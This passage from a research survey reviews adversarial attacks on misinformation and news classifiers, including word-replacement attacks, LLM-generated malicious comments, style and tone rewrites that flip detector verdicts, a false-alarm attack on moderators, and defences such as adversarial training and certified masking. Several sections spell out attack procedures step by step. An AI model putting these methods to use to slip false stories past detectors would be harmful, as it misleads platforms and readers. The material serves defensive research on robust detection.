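BeamAttack can find the important words with LIME, a method for explaining a model's decisions. LIME tests many altered versions of the text and fits a simple linear model that estimates each word's contribution. For some detectors, LIME worked better than deleting one word at a time on news and fact checking, but it takes hundreds of queries before the attack replaces anything.

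The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 99%, while the detailed analysis gives 97.16% across all tasks and detectors. The difference seems to come from the rumour threads, since the average without them is about 99%. On rumours, BeamAttack changed 80% of BERT's classifications and 87% of the adversarially trained RoBERTa's. Over a third of all successful attacks replaced just one word.

Changing a single word can still reverse a claim. Of the 100 TextTrojaners texts that people rated, 7 had kept their meaning, 63 had changed it and 30 made no sense. Yet the attack's fact-checking texts against the same detector had an average BLEURT score of 0.84. The mismatch may be partly because the attack uses BLEURT to choose its final version, which BODEGA then also grades with BLEURT. The attack therefore favours texts whose lost or altered meaning BLEURT scores don't reflect. As with BAE,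 the language model's suggestions can include words with the opposite meaning.

The success rate also depends on making thousands of queries per text. In the contest, TextTrojaners averaged 4,328 queries per news article to change all of BERT's classifications. Against the RoBERTa detector, it averaged 15,458 per rumour thread.

### Attacks with fewer queries

An attacker can save queries by learning from previous attacks. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) introduced XARELLO, which first trains on the victim model, using reinforcement learning to find out which changes tend to work. It then needs fewer queries for each new text, and it was especially effective against modern language models. However, the training takes many queries, and what XARELLO learns may become useless when the platform updates its detector.

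TREPAT works within a strict limit from the start. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) allowed 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. The attack has four steps:

1. It splits the text into sentences or shorter phrases.
2. A language model rewords each fragment, for example in a more informal style.
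3. A program compares the old and new wording and extracts the individual changes, such as "rise of" becoming "surge in".
4. The attack tries these changes on the original text, alone and then in combination. At each stage it keeps the five versions that lower the detector's confidence most.

A simpler version skips the last two steps and uses the reworded fragments as they are. The table shows how often each attack changed BERT's classification with at most 50 queries.

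| Attack | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | Hyperpartisan news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 35% | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| BERT-Attack, words in random order | 35% | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| BeamAttack | 24% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| TREPAT | 39% | 44% | 14% | 19% |
| TREPAT, simpler version | 56% | 64% | 17% | 30% |

BERT-Attack fails on news articles because ranking the words uses up all its queries. BeamAttack changed every verdict on these articles with thousands of queries but none when limited to 50, though the researchers say its settings could be better adapted to the limit. Limiting queries therefore protects long articles much better than single sentences. The simpler version of TREPAT changes the most verdicts, but on propaganda it rewrites so much of the sentence that the character similarity to the original is only 0.46.

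Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack. When they had a preference, they thought TREPAT preserved the meaning better in 64% of cases for propaganda and 75% for news articles. In fact checking, they found TREPAT's language more natural only 40% of the time. Because the comparisons are relative, they don't measure how many of the altered texts kept their meaning. TREPAT relies on the detector's confidence, so it would probably succeed less often on a platform that only accepts or rejects a post. Attacks such as *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which had an average success rate of 46.92%, rewrite the claim too freely for their changes to count as small edits.

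### Misleading comments under an unchanged article

Some detectors analyze an article's comments as well as its text, because readers often point out errors. An attacker can therefore change a story's classification by posting comments, without editing the story. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes a wider shift from attacking the text to attacking its social context and the evidence used to check it. Earlier comment attacks either generated misleading comments or copied real ones from other articles.

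In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2026) used three language models to write comments that distorted facts, relied on confused logic or appealed to emotion. They added these comments to real and false stories from the Chinese platform Weibo and to English-language rumours. The table gives F1 scores on the older of their two Weibo collections. The last column shows scores for detectors trained on malicious comments.

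| Detector | Original comments | Malicious comments added | Malicious comments, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model | 0.831 | 0.282 | 0.716 |
| CogniDir | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |

Emotional comments did the most harm, with an average attack success rate of 28.3%, compared with 24.1% for comments with confused logic and 20.6% for those that distorted facts. These rates overstate the effect because they evidently include mistakes that the detector made anyway. The average was already 14.5% with no malicious comments and rose to 28.7% with three.

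CogniDir trains on all three types of comment and adjusts the mix after each round, giving more weight to the types that cause the most trouble. For each type, let a be the detector's accuracy and q the typical probability it gives to the correct label. The vulnerability score s and the type's share p of the next round's comments are

s = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

p = (s + 1) / Σ(s + 1)

The sum covers all three types. Adding 1 keeps the shares close together. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 give shares of 32%, 34% and 34%. With only six comments per article, such differences barely change the mix. Yet F1 fell by about 16 points on average when Tong and colleagues replaced the vulnerability scores with random numbers, which is surprising. Repeating that test with a fixed, equal mix would show how much the adjustment contributes.

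The English test set has only 55 stories, 16 of them false, so its results are especially uncertain. On this set, CogniDir's F1 fell from 0.822 to 0.552 under attack and recovered to 0.812 after training. The same three language models wrote the comments for both training and testing, which makes the test easier than facing an unfamiliar attacker. Tong and colleagues did not extensively test the trained detector on comments from other models or on malicious comments from real users.

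## Does rewriting a story's style or tone change the verdict?

Rewriting a story in a different style or tone often changes a misinformation detector's verdict, even when the facts stay the same. Training detectors on rewritten articles prevents much of the damage. Detectors that look up evidence depend less on wording, but rewritten claims still got past three modern ones 20% to 40% of the time.

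### How rewriting differs from replacing words

Word-replacement attacks can produce phrases as odd as "hoax battalion leiter". A language model can instead rewrite the whole story in fluent English, leaving no odd words for a reader or a filter to catch. Bethany and colleagues measured the perplexity of political claims before and after rewriting. The originals averaged 207, while the versions that fooled fact-checking systems averaged between 73 and 111. A filter that looks for high perplexity would therefore be more likely to flag the originals.

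Rewriting can also change every stylistic cue at once. Suppose a detector associates false stories with loaded adjectives, short paragraphs and a chatty tone. Replacing five words might remove some of the adjectives, but rewriting the story as a news agency report removes all three cues. TREPAT, described earlier, falls between the two approaches because it extracts small edits from a language model's rewording.

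A limit on the number of changed words makes no sense for a style or tone rewrite, which may change almost every word. Researchers have to check whether the rewrite kept the factual claims, and they have usually checked only small samples.

### False stories in the style of CNN

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite false stories in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. They made three more test sets by using *The New York Times* instead of CNN, *The Sun* instead of the *National Enquirer*, or both.

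They tested 13 existing detectors on three collections, each with equal numbers of real and false articles. PolitiFact covers politics, GossipCop covers celebrities, and LUN contrasts reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, before and after the CNN and *National Enquirer* rewrites. A detector that gave every article the same label would score 0.33.

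| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.85 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |
| SheepDog | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.86 |

Wu and colleagues designed the SheepDog detector to resist these attacks. Among the other detectors, Llama 2 had the largest drop, losing 38 points on a 100-point scale on LUN. That was more than half its original score, although the paper describes it as a 38% decline.

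The test disguised real stories as well as false ones, though some later papers attribute this loss to the false ones alone. Someone who spreads false stories can't make other people's genuine reports read like a tabloid. The paper does not separate the false stories that passed from the real ones that detectors rejected, so the scores don't show how much such a person would gain.

The evidence that rewriting preserved the facts is also indirect. GPT-3.5 judged that the main claim carried over in 86% to 89% of comparisons, but these were between the originals and versions in an objective tone, not the newspaper imitations. GPT-3.5 had also written the versions it was judging. In one of the paper's examples, photos of someone smoking marijuana become photos of the person "allegedly" doing so, which weakens the claim.

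To train SheepDog, GPT-3.5 writes two new versions of each article, one in a sober tone and one in a sensational or emotional tone. Training then minimises

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

L_news penalises wrong verdicts on the original article. L_style is the average KL divergence between the model's verdict on the original and its verdict on each of the two new versions. L_attr trains the model to predict which of four problems, such as a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 found in each false article.

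Nearly all of the benefit comes from training on the rewritten versions. Removing them cut SheepDog's F1 on the restyled LUN articles from 0.86 to 0.53, about the same as RoBERTa's, while removing the list of problems cut it only to 0.85. However, GPT-3.5 wrote both the training versions and the attacks, so familiarity with its writing may have helped SheepDog.

### Neutral, positive and negative versions

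Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a language model to change only the emotional tone of news stories in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. When they made real stories negative and false ones positive, RoBERTa's F1 on PolitiFact fell from 0.81 to 0.60. SheepDog's fell from 0.90 to 0.78, so its training on different styles had not fully protected it.

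They also made a neutral, a positive and a negative version of every article and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each version was real or fake. The table shows how often the model judged GossipCop articles real, calculated from the published counts.

| Version | Real stories judged real | False stories judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 66% |
| Neutral | 80% | 75% |
| Positive | 49% | 45% |
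| Negative | 46% | 36% |

Tone affected the verdict more than truth did. The share of stories judged real was 34 to 38 percentage points lower for negative versions than for neutral ones, while real and false stories given the same treatment differed by at most 14 points.

False stories were most likely to pass as real when rewritten in a neutral tone. Of the 267 false stories that Llama detected in their original form, it labeled 128 as real in the neutral version, compared with 26 in the positive version and 34 in the negative one. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that legitimate news agencies try to report neutrally, while fake news often relies on emotion to persuade.

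Llama was a weak detector, classifying only 57% of the original GossipCop articles correctly. It did better on PolitiFact (74%), but after neutral rewriting it also missed 10 of the 22 false stories it had caught there.

Some detectors label neutrally worded stories fake. SheepDog did so for 93% of the real GossipCop stories after neutral rewriting. This may be because some detectors treat signs of machine writing as signs of fakery. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites research in which detectors misclassified real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it.

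An expert checked whether the rewritten PolitiFact articles kept the original facts, using ten articles for each tone. All ten neutral versions did, but only seven of the negative ones did, mostly because the model had altered quotations. Rewriting may therefore have made some real stories false, in which case the "fake" label was correct.

The researchers' own detector, AdSent, rewrites every article in a neutral tone before training on it or classifying it. On the neutral GossipCop articles, AdSent reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.40 for SheepDog. But using a language model to rewrite every incoming article adds computing time. In a later test on Chinese news, AdSent needed 84 times as much as MANTIS, a detector that classifies articles directly.

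### Training on the worst version of each article

*MANTIS*, from October 2026, uses GPT-5-mini to write six versions of an article, two each for style (mainstream and tabloid), emotion (neutral and more emotional) and framing (useful public information and attention-seeking). The model is instructed to keep the names, numbers, dates and degree of certainty. Two people compared 60 rewritten articles, including some in Chinese by another model, with the originals and agreed that 58 had kept their factual claims.

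Different changes fool a detector on different articles, so a defence that covers one kind of change can miss the others. Of the GossipCop articles that Llama 3.1 8B originally classified correctly, it misclassified 41 only when the style changed, 42 only when the emotion changed and 82 only when the framing changed.

MANTIS therefore picks the hardest version of each article at every training step. For an article x with the correct label y, it selects the version v to which the detector currently gives the highest loss:

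v\* = argmax_v [−log p(y | v)]

It then minimises a weighted sum of the losses on the original article and on the selected version:

λ × [−log p(y | x)] + (1 − λ) × [−log p(y | v\*)]

Suppose the detector gives the correct label a probability of 90% for the original and 80%, 75%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 30% for the six versions. MANTIS selects the version with 30%, which has a loss of 1.20, compared with 0.11 for the original. With λ = 0.714, the value used for GossipCop, the weighted sum is 0.42. As the detector improves on that version, another may become the hardest and be selected instead. After training, the detector can classify stories without rewriting them.

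In the tests, false stories were rewritten in the three more credible ways and real stories in the three less credible ways. The union attack success rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that at least one of the three rewrites flips.

| Detector | F1 on unaltered GossipCop | Union rate, GossipCop | Union rate, PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.75 | 17.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 0.53 | 9.6% | 24.7% |
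| SheepDog | 0.76 | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| AdSent | 0.78 | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.53 | 34.9% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on original articles | 0.78 | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| The same, with randomly chosen versions added | 0.77 | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| MANTIS (Llama 3.1 8B, with the hardest versions added) | 0.79 | 5.1% | 7.5% |

Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement. Training Llama on unaltered GossipCop articles cut the rate from 34.9% to 9.1%. Adding randomly chosen versions barely helped, while adding the hardest ones cut it to 5.1%. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so small differences there could be due to chance.

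The union rate favours detectors that nearly always give the same verdict, because a detector that never changed its verdict would score a perfect 0%. This may partly explain DeepSeek's low rate on GossipCop, where its F1 was only 0.53.

MANTIS also had an advantage, because the training and test versions came from the same model and followed the same instructions. It still did well on the newspaper imitations from Wu and colleagues, which it had not trained on. Its F1 on the four PolitiFact sets ranged from 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 for AdSent. It did much worse on Chinese news. After training on English GossipCop articles, it classified only 61% of unaltered Chinese articles correctly, and rewriting flipped 18.8% of its correct verdicts.

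### When the facts change and the verdict does not

A good detector should also change its verdict when a true story becomes false. Flores and Hao (2022) tested this on two BERT detectors in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*. One was trained on LIAR, the collection of short political statements described earlier, and the other on a Kaggle collection of news from the 2016 US election campaign.

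| Change to the text | Correct response | Verdicts changed, LIAR | Verdicts changed, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate sentences | change the verdict | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Replace a politician with one from the other party, which makes a true statement false | change the verdict | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Remove adverbs such as "totally" from false statements | keep the verdict | 0.0% | 0.9% |

One negation changed "can help" to "can not help" in a headline about the EU and Finland's role in settling the Syrian conflict. The Kaggle detector classified 98.8% of unaltered texts correctly but changed its verdict on only 3 in 1,000 negated ones, so it can't have reached that accuracy by checking whether the statements were true.

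The negation test is imperfect because the program did not always reverse a sentence's whole meaning, and reversing a few sentences in a long article need not change its overall credibility. The test with politicians' names is cleaner because Flores and Hao selected true statements that the new name would make false. The LIAR detector changed more verdicts, but it was right only 57.5% of the time before any edits, so its response is weak evidence that it detected the changes in meaning. For detectors that rarely changed their verdicts after any edit, keeping the same verdict when an adverb is removed is little evidence that they handle style changes well.

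Particular words did affect the Kaggle detector's verdicts. Some of the most influential were politicians' names that appeared only once or twice in the collection. Common names such as Trump and Obama had almost no effect on average, probably because they appeared in many different publications.

### Detectors that look up evidence

In the study mentioned earlier, Bethany and colleagues used 500 statements from PolitiFact to test four systems that look up evidence. For each system, the table compares the best older character- or word-level attack with GPT-4o's rewriting. The last column shows how often the rewriting still succeeded after the researchers added a defence.

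| System | Accuracy before attack | Best older attack | Rewriting | Rewriting, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.2% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.9% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.2% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.6% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

ClaimBuster, the oldest system, finds evidence by matching words. Rewriting changes the words, so the system often found no evidence and answered that it had too little information. The researchers counted that answer as an error, so the 97.0% does not mean that ClaimBuster accepted nearly every false claim.

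The three modern systems search the web and can find the same evidence for differently worded claims, but they may still make mistakes when they compare the claim with that evidence. Bethany and colleagues think Perplexity did best partly because it closely integrates searching and comparing. They also link higher accuracy to greater robustness, but Verifact was both more accurate and easier to fool than ICL, although both use Google Search. Four systems are too few to show which features matter.

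The defence has GPT-4o restate each claim in simple, direct language before the system checks it. This cut the attack's success rate by about half for Perplexity and Verifact and by about two thirds for ICL. The paper does not report how simplification affects accuracy on ordinary claims, or whether an attacker could adapt to it. Automatic checks, including one by GPT-4o, confirmed that the successful rewrites kept the original claims' meaning, but no people reviewed them.

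Another attack on fact-checkers that search the web had a similar effect, reducing their accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7% (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *DECEIVE-AFC*).

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, tested RoBERTa with and without the correct Wikipedia evidence to measure how much evidence helps. They used claims that a language model had reworded to be more persuasive. The table gives results for two collections of claims, FEVER and FEVEROUS. Both rates cover only claims that RoBERTa had classified correctly before the rewording.

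| | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
| True claims rejected | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |

Giving the detector evidence stopped most false claims from passing but made it reject more true ones. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because a persuasive version can go beyond what the evidence supports. Evidence gave much less protection against an attacker who could choose the most effective of 15 versions of each claim. This attacker still got 75.9% of false FEVER claims and 43.4% of false FEVEROUS claims accepted.

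A working system must also find the evidence itself. Leite and colleagues found that rewording reduced the share of relevant Wikipedia pages that appeared in the top five search results by 8 to 17 percentage points.

### Do detectors learn truth or presentation?

Detectors that see only the text seem to learn mostly how a story is presented. The most direct evidence comes from Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025). *Truth over Tricks* used a language model to add a misleading cue to the training data, for example by making most real stories positive in tone and most false ones negative, and reversed the pattern in the test data.

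BERT's average accuracy over 16 collections fell from 78% to 9%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so BERT had evidently learned to rely on tone and kept relying on it when it was misleading. In a similar experiment with simple and complex words, its accuracy fell to 7%. Mistral, a language model that classified the articles from a prompt without training on them, was not misled by the tone cue, but it was barely better than chance, scoring 52% with the cue and 54% without it.

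This experiment makes the cue much stronger than normal, so it shows what detectors can learn, not how much they usually rely on tone. Wan and colleagues also reversed patterns that already existed in the collections, with mixed results. Reversing the link between sentiment and truth cut the accuracy of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, from 90% to 31% on one rumour collection but had no effect on one of the news collections.

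The claim-only detector in Leite and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion. It classified 81% of the original FEVER claims correctly, although half were false and it had no evidence to check them against. It must have relied on the claims' wording or on facts learned in training.

Another possible explanation is that sensational rewriting may produce unfamiliar text, which would make the models worse at any task. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) raise this possibility in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, where they gave three prompted language models the rewritten articles from Wu and colleagues. Sober versions did little harm overall, while sensational and emotional ones cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. To test the explanation, they propose asking the models to classify the same articles by topic. If the models still recognised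 the topics but misjudged credibility, unfamiliar text would be a poor explanation.

The newspaper imitations did even more damage. On the most harmful of the four sets, the models' accuracy fell to between 31% and 41%, well below chance. On LUN, their confidence stayed near 95%. Singh, Goyal and Sharma also examined the models' answers at each layer of the network. The final layers reduced excess confidence on ordinary articles but not on restyled ones.

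Style can still be useful evidence when nobody is trying to hide it, because unreliable sites often write differently from reliable ones. But a detector that relies less on style does not necessarily judge facts. *FactGuard* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract the events from an article so that writing style matters less, but a detector could still learn that certain events or names tend to appear in false stories. The SheepDog, AdSent and MANTIS papers test whether rewording a story changes the verdict, but they don't test the effect of changing its facts.

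## Which defences hold up?

No defence tested on news text stops every kind of attack. Training classifiers on attacked articles cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 88% to 25% without lowering accuracy on unaltered articles. Other defences guarantee that the classifier's label won't change, but usually only if the attacker changes no more than about five words. Detectors have caught more than 97% of attacked articles, but only in tests where the attacker didn't try to evade them.

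### Training on attacked articles

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower the average loss on the training articles. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging permitted version of each article:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

S(x) is the set of permitted versions of article x, for example all those with up to 20 replaced words, and L is the loss. The attack searches for the version with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and training adjusts the classifier to reduce that loss (the outer minimum). MANTIS applies the same idea to six rewritten versions of a story, few enough to try them all. Word replacements produce far too many versions to try, so training has to use the ones an attack can find.

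Most attacks are too slow to run on every article throughout training. Some researchers therefore generate attacked articles once and add them to the training set, but the model's weak points change as it learns. Meng and colleagues adapted the geometry-based attack to handle many articles at once, so they could generate new attacked articles for each training batch.

They also tried contrastive pretraining, which needs no topic labels. A program alters each article so that its vector moves as far as possible from the original's. Training then pulls the two vectors together and pushes other articles away by minimising

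ℓ = −log [ exp(z·z′/τ) / Σ_k exp(z·z_k/τ) ]

Here z and z′ are the vectors of the original and altered articles, the sum covers z′ and the stored vectors of other articles, and τ is a constant. The table shows attack success rates against BERT on AG News. Each attack targeted the trained model directly.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Contrastive pretraining | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
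| Geometry-based (used in the training) | 86.2% | 76.5% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| TextFooler | 87.6% | 80.7% | 25.1% | 23.5% |
| PWWS | 63.6% | 55.9% | 26.1% | 24.7% |
| BAE | 17.9% | 14.1% | 10.7% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training reduced the number of successful attacks by 76% for the attack used in training, 71% for TextFooler, 59% for PWWS and 40% for BAE. TextFooler's reduction was probably so large because it filters substitute words with the same set of word vectors as the training attack. PWWS and BAE get their substitutes from other sources.

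Protection carried over less well on long film reviews than on AG News. The geometry-based attack's success rate fell from 98.7% to 51.4%, but TextFooler's fell only from 99.0% to 75.3%. The training may have helped more on AG News because a news classifier can use other clues to the topic once it has learned to give a few words less weight.

Contrastive pretraining helped little by comparison. Its main advantage is that it can use unlabelled text, and pretraining on encyclopedia entries instead of news still lowered TextFooler's success rate slightly, to 84.0%. Meng and colleagues also found that the average distance between the vectors of original and attacked articles was 2.4 after ordinary training, 1.8 after contrastive pretraining and 0.7 after adversarial training, while unrelated articles stayed about 4 apart. This fits their explanation that attacks exploit an encoder that places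 nearly identical texts far apart.

None of these tests included misspellings, insertions or rewriting. SEP-Attack still changed BERT's labels for a third of AG News items after BERT had been trained on HotFlip's edits.

### A cheaper version with word vectors

Searching for real words takes most of the time in adversarial training. A faster method shifts the word vectors v directly, in the direction g that increases the loss most:

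v′ = v + ε × g / ‖g‖

This takes one extra pass through the network, but the shifted vectors usually match no real word. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a refinement that picks points between a word's vector and those of its synonyms, which is closer to what an attacker can do.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the fast method, single-step training on word vectors, and found that it offered almost no protection. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, they ran four attacks on BERT models that detect rumours on Twitter. The most successful attack fooled an ordinary model 75.0% of the time and a model trained with the fast method 72.1% of the time.

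### Guarantees from a majority vote

A model that withstands today's attacks may fail against better attacks. Certified robustness removes that doubt for every possible attack within a stated limit. Early methods calculated, layer by layer, the range of outputs that any permitted replacement could produce, but this range becomes too wide to be useful in a network as large as BERT.

Zeng and colleagues' RanMASK works with any classifier. It makes many copies of an article, hides a random selection of words in each, classifies the copies and returns the most common label. The classifier also trains on masked text. An attack usually needs several changed words to work together, and few copies will show all of them. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the same method to search ranking, gives this as the reason masking works.

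The guarantee comes from counting copies. Take a 40-word sports report and suppose that RanMASK hides 90% of the words, leaving four visible. If the attacker changes d words, the share of copies that show at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(40 − d, 4) / C(40, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For five changed words, Δ is 1 − 52,360/91,390, or 42.7%. The remaining 57.3% of copies show only original words, so the attack can't affect their labels.

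Suppose 92% of 1,000 copies of the original report receive the label Sports. The true share is then at least 90%, with 95% confidence. At worst, the 42.7% of copies that show a changed word all switch from Sports to another label. Sports would keep at least 90% − 42.7% = 47.3% of the votes, which is not a guaranteed majority. With four changed words, it would keep at least 54.5%, so the report would still be labelled Sports.

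Zeng and colleagues tighten this bound. Some of the copies that show a changed word would not have voted for Sports anyway, so the attack can't take their votes away. Let p be the guaranteed share of votes for Sports, and β the share of the affected copies that voted for Sports before the attack. The verdict is certified if

p − β × Δ > 0.5

The last column of the table uses β = 0.9.

| Words changed | Copies showing a changed word (Δ) | Votes left for Sports, worst case | Votes left for Sports, β = 0.9 |
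|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.7% | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| 5 | 42.7% | 47.3% | 51.6% |
| 6 | 49.3% | 40.7% | 45.7% |

The fifth word depends on β, which the defender can only estimate. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows RanMASK's procedure, sets β roughly equal to the overall share of votes. That may be too optimistic, because attackers change the most telling words, and copies that show those words are probably more likely than average to have voted for the correct topic. The stricter rule in the third column avoids this problem.

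Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of AG News items against any change to five words, compared with two words for short film reviews. *MaskPure* shows how the limit depends on the share of words RanMASK hides.

| Words hidden | Accuracy on AG News | Changed words covered for more than half the items |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

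Hiding 90% of the words leaves about four in an average item, yet the vote is still right 91% of the time. This is good evidence that news items contain many separate clues to their topic.

### Random synonyms, insertions and shuffled words

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace words with random substitutes instead of hiding them. Each word has a set of up to 100 substitutes. If the attacker swaps a word for a synonym whose set is nearly the same, the random copies hardly change. Let q be the most that the attack can change any label's share of the votes. The verdict is certified if

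(share of the top label) − (share of the runner-up) − 2q > 0

For example, suppose an attacker replaces two words, and each new word shares 90% of its substitutes with the old one. Then q = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If Business has 80% of the votes and Sci/Tech 15%, the attack can lower Business to no less than 61% and raise Sci/Tech to no more than 34%. With five such replacements, q is 0.41 and the guarantee fails.

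SAFER builds each word's set of substitutes by following chains of synonyms, so many words have the same set as their synonyms. Swapping one word in a short chain for another then doesn't affect the vote, so SAFER can certify some texts even if the attacker replaces every word. With SAFER, 87.35% of BERT's classifications of long film reviews were both correct and certified against any such attack, whereas TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT's accuracy to 20.1%.

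SAFER's guarantee holds only if the attacker chooses replacements from its list of synonyms, so it doesn't cover misspellings, looser synonyms or replacements such as CLARE's "Qualcomm" for "the chipmaker". RanMASK's guarantee covers all of these as long as the number of changed words stays within its limit.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended certification to inserted, deleted and reordered words by adding a different kind of random noise for each. On AG News, 92.8% of BERT's predictions were both correct and certified against synonym substitutions, compared with 92.0% with SAFER. These figures appear to include predictions guaranteed only against small changes, and the share falls as the permitted change grows. For reordering, the share was 94.4% even when the noise shuffled the entire text, so the classifier hardly relies on word order to identify a topic.

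The paper's summary reports a 64% improvement over earlier methods. Most of that improvement comes from scoring SAFER as zero on the four attacks, out of five, that it was not designed to certify. On TextFooler, which both methods cover, the average difference is 1.5 percentage points.

*CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random words instead of masking them, and its guarantee covers any combination of insertions, deletions and replacements. On a collection of satirical news, deleting 90% of the words gave 93.2% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for an unprotected model, and the guarantee typically covered five edits. The articles average 385 words, so five edits are about 1.3% of the text.

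### What a certificate leaves out

TextFooler changed about nine words per AG News item in its developers' tests, well above RanMASK's typical limit. RanMASK's guarantee does not apply above that limit, though a larger change does not necessarily fool the classifier. None of these methods covers style rewrites.

A certificate also applies regardless of meaning, so RanMASK's covers any replacement of up to the permitted number of words, even one that changes the correct label. This matters little for topic classification, since replacing five words rarely turns a football report into business news. But it is a serious problem for a misinformation detector, which would be guaranteed to keep its original label after a small edit made a true claim false.

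### Looking for replaced words

Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to recognise altered articles. *RTD-Guard* uses a part of ELECTRA, a language model that learned to spot words another model had swapped into a text. Word-replacement attacks make similar swaps. The method has four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates how likely it is that each token is a replacement.
2. The program masks the five most suspicious tokens.
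3. The classifier processes the text with and without the masks.
4. If its confidence in the original label shifts by more than about 0.3, the program flags the text.

In one example, the classifier labelled an attacked sports item Sci/Tech with 63% confidence. Masking the suspicious words restored the Sports label with 98% confidence. Masking has less effect on how ordinary articles are classified because their oddest words tend to be names, which are often not the main clue to the topic.

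The table shows the share of attacked AG News items that each method caught when it was set to flag 10% of ordinary items. Strict TextFooler is the version with tighter limits on similarity and grammar.

| Method | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Strict TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| FGWS: replace rare words with common synonyms | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
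| WDR: remove each word in turn | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |

Deleting the suspicious words or replacing them worked about as well as masking them, so finding the right words matters more than how the defence changes them. RTD-Guard was tested only against word replacement and might do much worse against fluent rewrites by a language model.

### Making a detector raise false alarms

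An attacker may want to set off the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a website where human moderators check every text that the detector flags. If most of these texts turn out to have the right label, the moderators waste time and may stop trusting the detector or switch it off.

RedHerring first finds the word that the classifier depends on most. It then uses BERT to generate words to insert beside that word, and tries them one by one until one triggers the detector while the classifier stays correct. If none works, it keeps the most promising insertion and moves on to the next word. The attack needs confidence scores from both the classifier and the detector, which a real website would probably not reveal.

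The table shows the published AG News figures averaged over three classifiers. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the text's vectors and flags the text if its label changes.

| Detector | Ordinary items correctly left unflagged | RedHerring items left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| WDR | 86.9% | 60.5% |
| FGWS | 83.3% | 34.9% |
| UAPAD | 87.3% | 42.0% |

Rusert reports that the RedHerring attack lowered detection accuracy by an average of 39 points for WDR, 61 for FGWS and 36 for UAPAD across news and three collections of film reviews. The detailed results show slightly larger drops for FGWS (62) and UAPAD (39). The classifiers became 3 to 8 points more accurate on average under attack, because RedHerring rejects insertions that cause a classification error.

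Calling these flags false alarms is debatable, since someone did tamper with the text, but Rusert argues that a moderator will see them as false. Three people who saw the text and both verdicts agreed with the detector on 41% of RedHerring texts, 67% of PWWS texts and 87% of unaltered ones. These figures are rough because there were only 40 texts of each type.

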